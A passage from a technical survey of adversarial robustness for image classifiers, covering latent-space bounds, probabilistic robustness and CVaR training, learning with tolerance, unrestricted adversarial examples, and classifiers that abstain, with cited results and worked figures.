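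In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) object that people seem to classify images robustly. They suggest that L may have to be extremely large for a generator to fit real images, in which case the bound in pixels would give little information. The bound on code changes does not depend on L.

### When latent space helps

Robustness is easier to achieve in latent space when the code is short and the permitted change is small. For example, if images come from a ten-number Gaussian code and a classifier's 1% of errors form a half space in that code, changes of length up to 0.3 expose only about 2% of images to errors. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) reports a related experiment with pixel changes, in which models with codes of different lengths were fitted to handwritten zeros and sixes and the best possible classifier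 for each model was attacked. In the examples shown, the classifier failed at an L-2 change of 22.6 with a one-number code, 11 with ten numbers and 7 with 100.

Long codes are vulnerable to small changes, just as pixels are. By the bound above, for nearly every 100-number code, a change of 18% of its norm can alter the answer. Exhaustive search over 100 numbers is also impossible, so a defender has to rely on certificates or on attacks that may miss errors.

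The problem also returns if the attacker can submit images that the generator would never produce, as ordinary pixel attacks do. Fawzi and colleagues' remedy is to give any input x′ the label that the original classifier assigns to the nearest image the generator can produce. If an attacker moves a generated image x to x′, that nearest image is no further from x′ than x is, so by the triangle inequality it lies within twice the attack's length of x. Therefore, if the original classifier withstands changes up to a given size between generated images, the new one withstands arbitrary changes up to at least half that size. The remedy needs an accurate generator and an exact search over its codes for every input, and the exact search is hard with a neural network.

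### Robustness to one set and attacks from another

A smaller allowed set leaves out more changes. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, L-infinity training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the rotation-and-shift grid only from 2.8% to 6.0%, but on handwritten digits it lowered accuracy from 26% to 1.2%.

Attackers can also combine changes. Li and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network classified 21.4% of images correctly under rotations of up to 30°. Adding brightness changes of up to 20% reduced this to 9.0%, and also adding an L-2 change of at most 0.05 reduced it to 0.4%. Their certified accuracy fell much less, from 63.6% to 55.2%, but the undefended network's failure under such a small added L-2 change shows that it is unsafe to assume an attacker will only rotate an image or change its brightness.

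Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* that two norm balls with the same centre and volume can barely overlap in high dimension. In two dimensions, a square and a circle of equal area overlap by about 91%. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.031 lies about 0.99 from the centre in L-2 distance, with a standard deviation of 0.008. The L-2 ball of equal volume has a radius of 0.83, so it contains less than one part in 10^25 of the L-infinity ball.

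Araujo and colleagues also checked where actual attacks on CIFAR-10 ended up, since volume alone does not determine this. None of their multi-step L-2 attacks ended inside the L-infinity ball, and none of their L-infinity attacks ended inside the L-2 ball.

| Training | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Accuracy under L-2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 43% | 37% |
| L-2 | 37% | 52% |

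Each defence still gave considerable protection against the other attack, so robustness can extend beyond the set used in training even when the two sets barely overlap. This isn't guaranteed, since Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the shortest L-2 change, reduced the L-infinity-trained network's accuracy to 0%.

The obvious response is to require robustness over a union of sets. Araujo and colleagues trained on L-2 and L-infinity attacks together. This training worked well against multi-step attacks of both kinds but failed against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Tramèr and Boneh's 50% robust accuracy on digits, described earlier, shows how hard robustness to a union can be to achieve even on simple images.

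Certifying a classifier on a union of two sets can also protect it against changes in neither set. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, derive what certificates for an L-1 ball and an L-infinity ball imply for the norms in between. If the L-1 radius is 3 and the L-infinity radius is 0.03, the largest L-2 ball inside the union has radius 0.061 in 3,072 dimensions and 0.031 in 150,528. But if the classifier's scores are linear functions of the input throughout the region, its answer also stays the same throughout the convex hull of the union, which includes every point on a straight line between two points of the union. The L-2 radius is then 0.3 in any dimension where neither ball contains the other. Croce and Hein therefore train networks to have large linear regions around the training images. On four datasets, they obtained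 the first networks with useful certificates for L-1, L-2 and L-infinity at once.

No union contains every change an attacker might think of, so some tests use changes that the defence did not train on. Wong and Kolter held back three kinds of corruption from training. Their network correctly classified 89.9% of images with these corruptions, compared with 85.0% for a network trained directly on the other corruptions and 68.1% for one with standard training. Li and colleagues tested on two public collections of corrupted images at the highest severity. Their network had trained on blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, whereas the AugMix method trains on random mixtures of image alterations.

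| Network | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.9% | 18.3% |
| AugMix | 65.6% | 25.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 67.4% | 21.9% |

Nobody chose these corruptions to fool a particular network, so they are a much easier test than the deliberate attacks in *MultiRobustBench*, where every model failed badly against at least one attack.

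## Protection against most changes, and learning with tolerance

Probabilistic robustness requires a classifier to withstand most of the changes in an allowed set instead of all. This makes robustness much easier to test and reduces accuracy on unchanged inputs less, but an attacker can search for the rare changes that still cause errors.

### Failing on a small share of changes

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a probability distribution over the allowed changes δ, such as the uniform distribution over a norm ball, and a permitted failure rate ρ. A classifier fails at x only if a random change causes an error with probability above ρ:

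$$R_\rho(h) = \Pr_x\Big[\Pr_\delta\big[h(x+\delta) \ne c(x)\big] > \rho\Big]$$

This is a corrupted-instance definition. With ρ = 1%, a classifier can misclassify about 10^3778 of the 10^3780 images in the usual 8/255 ball around a CIFAR-10 image and still meet the definition.

Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training sacrifices too much to protect against a few rare events. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of training methods for probabilistic robustness, adds that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. Both arguments are strongest when changes are accidental. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer whose model rejects a customer. The insurer may want to show that small errors in the customer's data would not have changed the decision.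 They use the prediction-change definition because the correct decision may be unknown.

To train for the new definition, Robey and colleagues use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Here it is the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes. If ℓ(δ) is the loss after change δ, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_\alpha\Big\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(0,\ \ell(\delta)-\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

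1. Draw a batch of random changes to each training image and compute the loss for each one.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and lower it if fewer do. Repeat a few times.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the losses above α, and ignore the rest.

Step 2 is a convex problem with one unknown, whereas adversarial training searches thousands of coordinates for the worst change. Setting ρ = 1 gives ordinary training on random noise, and smaller values move the method towards the worst case. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The last two columns show the share of images on which the classifier met the probabilistic definition.

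| Training | Unaltered | Multi-step attack | ρ = 10% | ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.4% | 1.3% | 86.4% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 47.1% | 83.2% | 82.3% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 91.5% | 88.6% |

CVaR training kept nearly all the ordinary accuracy and had the best probabilistic scores, but it gave no protection against the attack. Its advantage over adversarial training came from a higher starting accuracy, since the CVaR network lost about five points between the first column and the last, while the adversarially trained network lost about two. On handwritten digits at ρ = 1%, adversarial training scored 98.3% and CVaR 98.5%, but their accuracies under attack were 94.5% and 26.0%.

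### Work since 2022

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, try to keep more of the worst-case protection. They use noisy gradient steps to generate altered images that are close to the original but have a high loss. They then train on these images, weighting each in proportion to exp(−βL), where L is its loss, so the most damaging images count slightly less.

On CIFAR-10, one network trained this way resisted 80.6% of random changes at the largest noise scale, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under a multi-step attack was 32.5%, compared with 45.8%. At the smallest noise scale the two scores were 95.5% and 95.3%, so standard adversarial training already provided nearly all of the benefit there. (These scores exceed the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, so they presumably cover only images that the network classified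 correctly to begin with.)

Zhang and colleagues justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness that involves the relative entropy between two distributions. When the terms are written out, most of them cancel and leave a simple inequality:

$$\Pr_\delta[\text{error}] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_\delta[L(x+\delta)]}{L_{\min}}$$

L_min is the smallest loss at any misclassified input. For the usual cross-entropy loss it is at least ln 2, or 0.69, because the model gives the true label of a misclassified input a probability of at most one half. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise therefore guarantees a failure rate of at most 1%, in any dimension.

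This inequality is a good reason to train on random noise, but it does not explain why training on deliberately harmful images works better. The evidence for the weights is mixed. Removing them lowered the score at the largest noise scale by 3.1 points for one network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and made no difference for another. With β = 0.001, the example value that Zhang and colleagues give, an image with a loss of 5 counts only 0.5% less than one with no loss.

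### Testing without regard to dimension

A probabilistic guarantee is easy to check by sampling. If random changes cause errors at a rate of ρ or more, the chance that N independent samples contain no error is at most (1 − ρ)^N. This bound falls to 5% when N is about 3/ρ.

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free samples needed | Time at 10,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.03 seconds |
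| One in a million | 3.0 million | 5 minutes |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 3.5 days |

The calculation does not involve the number of pixels. The samples can come from any distribution, and the tester needs only the classifier's answers. Robey and colleagues drew a hundred random changes per image to measure average accuracy. If none of the hundred caused an error, that would rule out a failure rate above about 3% for that image.

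Scher and Trügler nevertheless describe their sampling method as suitable only for inputs with few dimensions. A serious obstacle in high dimension is that they model realistic changes separately for each application, and it is much harder to describe how thousands of related measurements go wrong together than how four or five do. The sample count does not limit the dimension. The guarantee covers only the distribution the tester chose, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the case where that distribution is unknown.

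### How close the remaining errors are

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues linked errors in random noise to nearby adversarial examples in 2019. The link is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the fact about half spaces that also gave the bound for latent codes. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an image, and suppose that a share μ of the noisy copies are misclassified. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within

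$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

of an error. The noise itself has a typical length of σ√d, or about 55σ for 3,072 coordinates.

| Error rate in noise | Half the noisy copies are within | Share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% |
| One in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% |
| One in 10^669 | 55σ | 100% |

Three million error-free samples are therefore compatible with errors at less than a tenth of the noise's length. For the nearest error to be as far away as the full length of the noise, the error rate would have to be about one in 10^669, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. What the test implies about an attacker depends on the dimension, even though the test itself does not.

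These distances are for the noisy copies, and they apply to the clean image only if the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat nearby. With a flat boundary and an error rate of one in a million, the clean image is 4.75σ from the nearest error. With a curved boundary, it may be much further away. Suppose the classifier errs only on points more than 59σ from the clean image, which also gives an error rate of about one in a million. A typical noisy copy is then less than 4σ from an error, even though the clean image is 59σ from one. The nearest error may also be much closer than 4.75σ, because noise has a negligible chance of landing in a small error region right next to the image.

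Randomised smoothing removes this uncertainty by changing the classifier. At the same error rate, its certificate covers changes of up to 4.75σ to the clean image itself.

The same arithmetic explains how the CVaR network could do so well against random changes and so badly under attack. Suppose a classifier's errors depend on an equally weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, and 1% of random changes in the 8/255 ball cause an error. Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out in the sum, so an attacker who moves every pixel in the harmful direction needs only about 0.2/255 per pixel, a fortieth of the permitted amount. If only one in a million random changes causes an error, the attacker needs about 0.4/255 per pixel.

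Robey and colleagues present the weakness of random changes as an advantage. They analyse two classes that form round Gaussian clouds, with changes drawn uniformly from an L-2 ball. To withstand 99% of the changes in 3,072 dimensions, a linear classifier needs a margin of only 4.2% of the ball's radius. The loss of accuracy therefore shrinks as 1/√d for any fixed tolerance ρ above zero, but does not shrink when ρ = 0. Which result applies depends on whether the changes are random or someone selects them.

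In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) propose a measure between the two extremes. They note that adversarial examples in an L-2 ball are far too rare to count by random sampling. For L-infinity, they pick a random corner of the ball, let an attack alter only m randomly chosen coordinates of it, and find the smallest m that produces an error. If the corners that cause errors are scattered at random and make up a share s of all corners, m is about log₂(1/s). If that share is one in a million, m is about 20, so an attacker who controls 20 coordinates can find an error that would take about a million attempts to find by random sampling. If the share is one in 10^300, m is about 1,000, which is fewer than a third of the coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image.

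Olivier and Raj tested defences on CIFAR-10 that strong attacks had already broken, and found that most did not reduce the number of successful changes. Training on randomly altered images did reduce it, though not by enough to raise accuracy under attack. The measure can therefore detect partial progress that robust accuracy misses, but a network that improves on it may still fail against every determined attacker.

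### Comparing the learner with a slightly larger ball

Learning with tolerance still requires withstanding every change, but it relaxes the standard for learning. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, motivate this by noting that nobody knows the exact radius at which changes stop being harmless. It therefore makes little sense to demand the best possible performance at a somewhat arbitrary radius.

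Let H be the set of classifiers that a learner considers, and let R_r(h) be robust risk at radius r. Ordinary robust learning requires the learner's output ĥ to come within η of the best classifier in H at radius r. Tolerant learning requires

$$R_r(\hat h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in H} R_{(1+\gamma)r}(h) + \eta$$

with high probability over the training examples. With γ = 0.1, the learner competes at radius r against the best classifier for a radius 10% larger. If no classifier in H does well at the larger radius, the guarantee is weak.

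The VC dimension of H and the doubling dimension of the space determine how many examples this takes. The VC dimension, v, measures how flexible H is by the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. Straight lines in a plane can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. The doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For ordinary distance, k grows in proportion to the ambient dimension, even when the data are low-dimensional, because the attacker can move anywhere in the space.

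Without tolerance, the best known general method may need a number of examples exponential in v. Ashtiani and colleagues first analyse a simple method with tolerance. It moves each training example to a random nearby point, trains an ordinary classifier on the moved points, and labels each new input by a majority vote of the classifier's outputs at points around it. The number of examples it needs is proportional to v, but also to (1 + 1/γ)^{O(k)}. The proof assumes that some classifier in H makes no errors at the larger radius.

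Their second method, based on compression, drops that assumption. A compression scheme reconstructs a classifier from a small selection of the training examples, which limits how far it can overfit the rest. The number of examples becomes, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{k\,v\,\log(1+1/\gamma)}{\eta^2}.$$

For γ = 0.1 and k = 3,072, and ignoring constants, the factor that depends on dimension falls from about 10^3199 to about 7,400.

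### A simpler learner and the dimension that remains

The compression method is too complicated to be practical. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) obtains a similar bound with a two-step method. The first step finds the classifier h in H with the fewest robust errors on the training data at radius (1 + γ)r. The second gives each input z the majority label that h assigns within γr of z. The proof for the case where some classifier in H makes no errors at the larger radius shows why the bound depends on the dimension.

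1. Suppose the majority vote is wrong at some z within r of a natural input x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the small ball around z.
2. The small ball lies inside the ball of radius (1 + γ)r around x and fills a share (γ/(1 + γ))^d of its volume. So h is wrong on at least half that share of the larger ball.
3. A finite set of check points in the larger ball is enough to hit every error region of that size. The number of check points grows exponentially with d.
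4. The number of training examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of check points, which is proportional to d.

The learner never has to construct the check points. The general theorem replaces the doubling dimension with the volume ratio in step 2, so it also covers allowed sets that are not balls. For balls in ordinary space, however, the volume ratio depends on d, so the number of examples still grows in proportion to d log(1 + 1/γ). The first step also assumes that the learner can find the classifier with the fewest robust errors, which is hard when the classifiers are neural networks.

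The vote is necessary in general, because the same work proves that no learner restricted to classifiers in H can always succeed, even with tolerance and a VC dimension of 1. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, avoid the vote by assuming that every point lies in some ball on which the classifier's answer is constant. Minimising robust errors then works for allowed sets of any shape, again with a number of examples roughly proportional to v and d.

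They also prove a lower bound exponential in d, but on the number of random draws rather than training examples. If a learner can explore an unknown allowed set of diameter D only by drawing random points from it, some problems require on the order of (D/γ)^d draws, where γ is now an absolute distance. For D/γ = 10 and 3,072 coordinates, that is 10^3072 draws. Random sampling therefore cannot replace an attack algorithm during training, just as it cannot during testing.

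Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, asked whether the remaining dependence on dimension could be removed when inputs arrive one at a time. They count the learner's mistakes on T unaltered inputs, then subtract the number of inputs on which the best classifier in H errs somewhere within distance γ. The difference is at most about

$$\sqrt{T\,v\,\log C},$$

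where C is the number of balls of radius γ needed to cover the input space. For a ball of radius 1, log C is at most d log(1 + 2/γ). They also prove that, in every such space, some set of classifiers makes the bound tight, so dependence on dimension is unavoidable in general.

Particular sets of classifiers can do better. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1, and some flat boundary through the origin separates the classes and stays at least γ away from every input. Then the perceptron, a simple algorithm from 1958, makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, whatever the number of dimensions d. But Montasser and colleagues point out that the lengths of inputs often grow as √d. If the lengths grow this way and the margin γ stays fixed, the limit becomes d/γ².

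### Radii that follow the data

Classes may be far apart in one region and close together in another, so a fixed radius small enough for the crowded region requires too little robustness elsewhere. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) shows that fixed balls around training examples can also waste data.

They assume that each class lies on a surface of dimension k in a d-dimensional space, and that an attacker may move any point on the surface by up to ε in L-2. The classifier must then be right throughout a tube of radius ε around the surface. The tube has all d dimensions even if the surface has only two. For n training examples on surfaces with total k-dimensional volume V, balls of radius ε around the examples cover at most a share

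$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d-k}{2}+1\big)}{\Gamma\big(\tfrac d2+1\big)}\cdot\frac{n\,\epsilon^k}{V}$$

of the tube, where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. One of their examples has two parallel square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 apart. With ε = 1, 450 training examples are enough for the balls to cover both sheets. In 3,072 dimensions, however, those balls cover at most 0.12% of the tube, and covering all of it would take at least 390,000. For data with 20 dimensions, the minimum is about 10^27 balls for every part of the surface with volume ε^20.

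Training on slightly larger balls removes the dependence on the ambient dimension d. If a point is at distance ε from a flat sheet, and the part of the sheet directly below it is within δ of a training example, then by Pythagoras the point is within √(ε² + δ²) of that example. Balls 10% larger than the attack therefore cover the whole tube if every point on the sheet is within 0.46ε of a training example. The number of examples still grows exponentially with k, the dimension of the data.

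A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, needs fewer examples. It gives the same label to every input in an example's Voronoi cell, the set of inputs closer to that example than to any other. When examples are dense, these cells are narrow along the surface and long in the directions that leave it, which attacks on low-dimensional data mostly use. For two parallel flat sheets, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a learner guaranteed to be right only within balls around the training examples, each reaching halfway to the other sheet, needs at least 2^{k/2} times as many examples as nearest neighbour, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20.

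The learner in this theorem may behave arbitrarily outside its balls, which real networks do not do. But experiments with networks on the square sheets gave similar results. Adversarial training left errors within the training radius, and attacks found them at smaller distances as the ambient dimension rose. Raising the number of examples from 450 to 6,498 made the network more robust, but still less robust than nearest neighbour with 450.

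The results on handwritten digits are harder to interpret. At an L-infinity radius of 0.5, nearest neighbour was 78% accurate on images on which an adversarially trained network scored 0%, but those images had been made to fool the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbour did fool it, though many of the resulting images had begun to look like the new digit, so some of the new labels may be correct under the error-region definition.

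Khoury and Hadfield-Menell later proposed using Voronoi cells in adversarial training, which lets the attack move a training image anywhere in its cell instead of within a fixed ball. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri developed a related definition in 2021. Their neighbourhood-preserving classifier agrees with the most accurate possible classifier wherever data occur, and gives every other input the label of the nearest point where data occur. The protected distance therefore depends on how far apart the classes are. If two classes are 2 apart, a point on the edge of one is protected against changes of length up to 1. If they are 0.2 apart, it is protected against changes of up to 0.1.

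Both definitions require a distance, though not a radius, and the boundary depends on which distance is used. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for two concentric spheres in d dimensions, the boundary furthest from both in L-infinity comes within an L-2 distance of order 1/√d of the inner sphere. For photographs, the nearest image in pixel distance may show something else. Both definitions also assign a label to every possible input, including static, because some data point is always nearest.

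## Unrestricted inputs and the option to abstain

A classifier that may abstain does not need a label for static. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, combined this option with the widest possible allowed set. The attacker may submit any image, which need not resemble an original, as long as people can label it without hesitation. If U is the set of such inputs and ⊥ stands for abstaining, an attack succeeds when

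$$x' \in U \quad\text{and}\quad h(x') \notin \{c(x'), \bot\}.$$

This is the error-region condition, except that ambiguous inputs and abstentions do not count as errors. It does not average over natural inputs, so the defence fails if it makes even one confident mistake anywhere in U.

Without abstention, a classifier would have to be right about every bird anyone could photograph or render. But a classifier that always abstains never makes a mistake, so the definition also needs a coverage requirement, a minimum share of ordinary inputs that the classifier must answer correctly. Brown and colleagues set this minimum at 80%. The classifier may abstain on every altered image.

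The usual 8/255 balls around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images contain about one in 10^3614 of the possible images of that size. Most images outside the balls are static, which doesn't count as a valid attack, but nearly every photograph of that size that anyone will ever take is also outside them.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, September 2018) announced a public contest based on this definition. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to the model and its code, and could use photographs, 3D rendering, image editing or anything else.

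At least three people would judge each submitted image, and all of them had to be certain that it showed one of the two objects and not the other. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large in the frame. These rules favour the defender, because one doubtful judge is enough to disqualify an attack. The first defence to survive 90 days of attacks with prize money on offer would win half of the prize pool.

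The warm-up used three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tried a grid of rotations and shifts. SPSA searched an L-infinity ball by estimating how the model's scores respond to small changes, and the boundary attack looked for changes with a small L-2 norm using only the model's decisions. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, preserves the leaderboard, which reports accuracy at 80% coverage.

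| Model | Clean | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues showed this with a mock defence that added random noise to each image and rounded the model's scores to 0 or 1. The noise kept moving the boundary that one attack follows, and the rounding hid the small score changes that the other, SPSA, relies on. The defence stopped both norm-ball attacks without improving the underlying model.

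The full contest probably never started, so probably nobody has tested a defence under the complete rules. According to a status note from April 2020, the organisers were checking the last entry in the table and preparing to launch. The project's code last changed in September 2020, and a directory entry updated in December 2025, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, still gives that date.

### The 2021 ImageNet competition

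A later competition did run, but it tested only attackers. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams. The teams altered photographs to fool networks they could not inspect.

In the first two stages, a formula multiplied three scores: the attack's success rate, the naturalness of the images as a group, and their closeness to the originals under LPIPS. The LPIPS score was meant to stop teams from submitting unrelated pictures found online. In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority judged that the meaning had changed, the image scored zero. The judges also rated its visual quality on a five-level scale.

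These rules are closer to the corrupted-instance definition than to Brown and colleagues', because every attack starts from a given image and must keep its label. The networks also had no option to abstain. The winning team used an ordinary L-infinity attack. For each image, it tried radii from 4/255 to 64/255 and kept the smallest one that fooled a set of substitute networks. It scored 2,210 out of 5,000, ahead of a team that hid its changes in fine detail and scored 2,114. Norm-ball attacks can therefore be competitive even when the rules allow much more than norm-bounded changes.

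### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner with the option to abstain can limit its errors on any test inputs. They assume that there are two labels and that the true rule belongs to a known set of classifiers C with VC dimension v. The learner trains a classifier on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows this classifier, then takes n fresh inputs from the same source and replaces any number of them with inputs of their choice. The learner sees the whole altered batch, without labels, before deciding which inputs to answer.

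Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a classifier h in C that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier in C that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree and return to step 2.
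4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining inputs with h.

The true rule is a candidate in step 2 because it agrees with h on all the training examples, so the algorithm could not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch. The algorithm never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source, so it is unlikely to reject many of them. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, which limits how complicated the rejection rule can become.

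With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong and the share of the original, unaltered inputs that it would reject are both at most

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}\log_2(2n)} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The number of coordinates doesn't appear in either limit. For example, a linear rule based on nine fixed measurements of an image has a VC dimension of 10 however many pixels the image has. With 100,000 training examples, 100,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, both limits for this rule are 5.9%.

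The learner can accept more rejections in exchange for fewer errors. The table gives the limits for the same rule.

| Errors, at most | Clean inputs rejected, n = 100,000 | Clean inputs rejected, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 18% | 2.1% |
| 6% | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, up to constants and logarithms, no learner can improve on ε* for every set of classifiers.

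The guarantee is much weaker than Brown and colleagues' standard of no confident mistakes. An error limit of 5.9% allows 5,900 mistakes in a batch of 100,000, and all of them could be on the attacker's inputs, so an attacker who submits only a few thousand could succeed with every one. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many altered inputs the learner rejects. If half the batch is new but legitimate, such as lung scans from patients with a new disease, the learner may reject that entire half.

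The learner needs access to the test batch before it decides what to reject. If it had to fix its rejection rule in advance, an attacker who found one confident mistake could fill the batch with copies of it and raise the error rate to 100%. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a version of this attack on handwritten letters. They took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel slightly in each. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but does not use the test batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on a test set that included the copies. A simple version of their own method, which trains one classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

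The true rule also has to fit the data almost perfectly. If the best rule in C is wrong on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and clean rejections both stay below 3.5%. Rejectron must also be able to find the classifier in C with the fewest errors on any data, which is hard for neural networks. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) gives evidence that learning with this kind of guarantee takes more computation than ordinary learning from correct labels, but less than learning from labels with arbitrary errors. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that an efficient method for accepting or rejecting a whole test set can be turned into one that rejects individual inputs.

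### When answers cannot wait for a batch

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel and Hanneke, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of their own. The learner is penalized for every mistake and for abstaining on clean inputs, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. In the basic version, it sees the true label after each round.

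In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) proved that a learner that knows the distribution of clean inputs can keep its mistakes to at most v ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) over T inputs, while wrongly abstaining no more than twice on average. For v = 10 and a million inputs, the bound is 480 mistakes.

Learners rarely know the clean distribution. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee that doesn't require this knowledge and holds for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. When the learner balances the two kinds of error, their bound grows as T^(3/4). Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(vT), which is about 3,200 errors of each kind in the same example, ignoring constants. They also proved that the trade-off is the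 best possible.

Those two bounds hold only if the attacker chooses all the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues have guarantees against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers, for some sets of classifiers, including linear ones. For linear classifiers on p coordinates, the bound on mistakes includes a term that grows as p⁵. With 3,072 coordinates, p⁵ is about 3 × 10^17, so the bound is too large to be useful for any realistic stream of images. It is an upper limit, and a better algorithm might remove the term.

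### Does this escape the dependence on dimension?

Classifiers that can abstain on unrestricted inputs may escape the concentration theorems, because those theorems depend on adversarial inputs being close to the original ones, and unrestricted inputs don't have to be. A classifier that abstains whenever it might be wrong also has no error region to expand. Rejectron's guarantee doesn't use a distance.

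But the VC dimension often depends on the number of coordinates. A linear classifier on p coordinates has a VC dimension of p + 1, which is 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training examples, ε* is 143%, and an error bound above 100% guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 5.9% would take about 46 million labelled examples and as many test inputs. The guarantee is independent of ambient dimension only if someone has already found a small set of rules that contains the right one.

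The expansion argument also applies to the inputs on which a classifier abstains. Suppose a classifier of random 10,000-bit strings abstains on 20% of them, as the contest would allow. For 99% of strings, flipping about 160 bits is then enough to make it abstain. Under Brown and colleagues' definition this is not a failure, but it would serve an attacker who wants to stop a service from working.

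Norm-ball attacks that keep the true label also remain allowed. Abstention makes them easier to resist, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is at most a factor of two in the radius, if computation is free. Suppose a classifier answers x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the same label or abstains. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never abstains and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

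1. If the original classifier answers the input x′, give that answer.
2. If it abstains, search within ε/2 of x′ for an input that it does answer, and give that label.

If x′ is within ε/2 of x, the search must find a point, because x itself qualifies. Any point it finds is within ε of x by the triangle inequality, so that point has the right label. The argument works for any distance that obeys this inequality and needs no extra training data.

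A CIFAR-10 classifier that answered 80% of clean images correctly and made no confident mistakes within 16/255 of them would therefore imply a classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 8/255. That is above the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached. Some images lose their clear label within 16/255, and Brown and colleagues' definition would not count mistakes on those. Tramèr applied the same test to 14 published detectors of adversarial examples. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector's claim implied 75% robust accuracy at an L-2 radius where the best classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

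The search in step 2 is impractical for a neural network, so abstention could still help by saving computation. Certified defences are consistent with the factor of two. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and an efficient detector had 37% at 8/255.

### Rejecting everything unfamiliar

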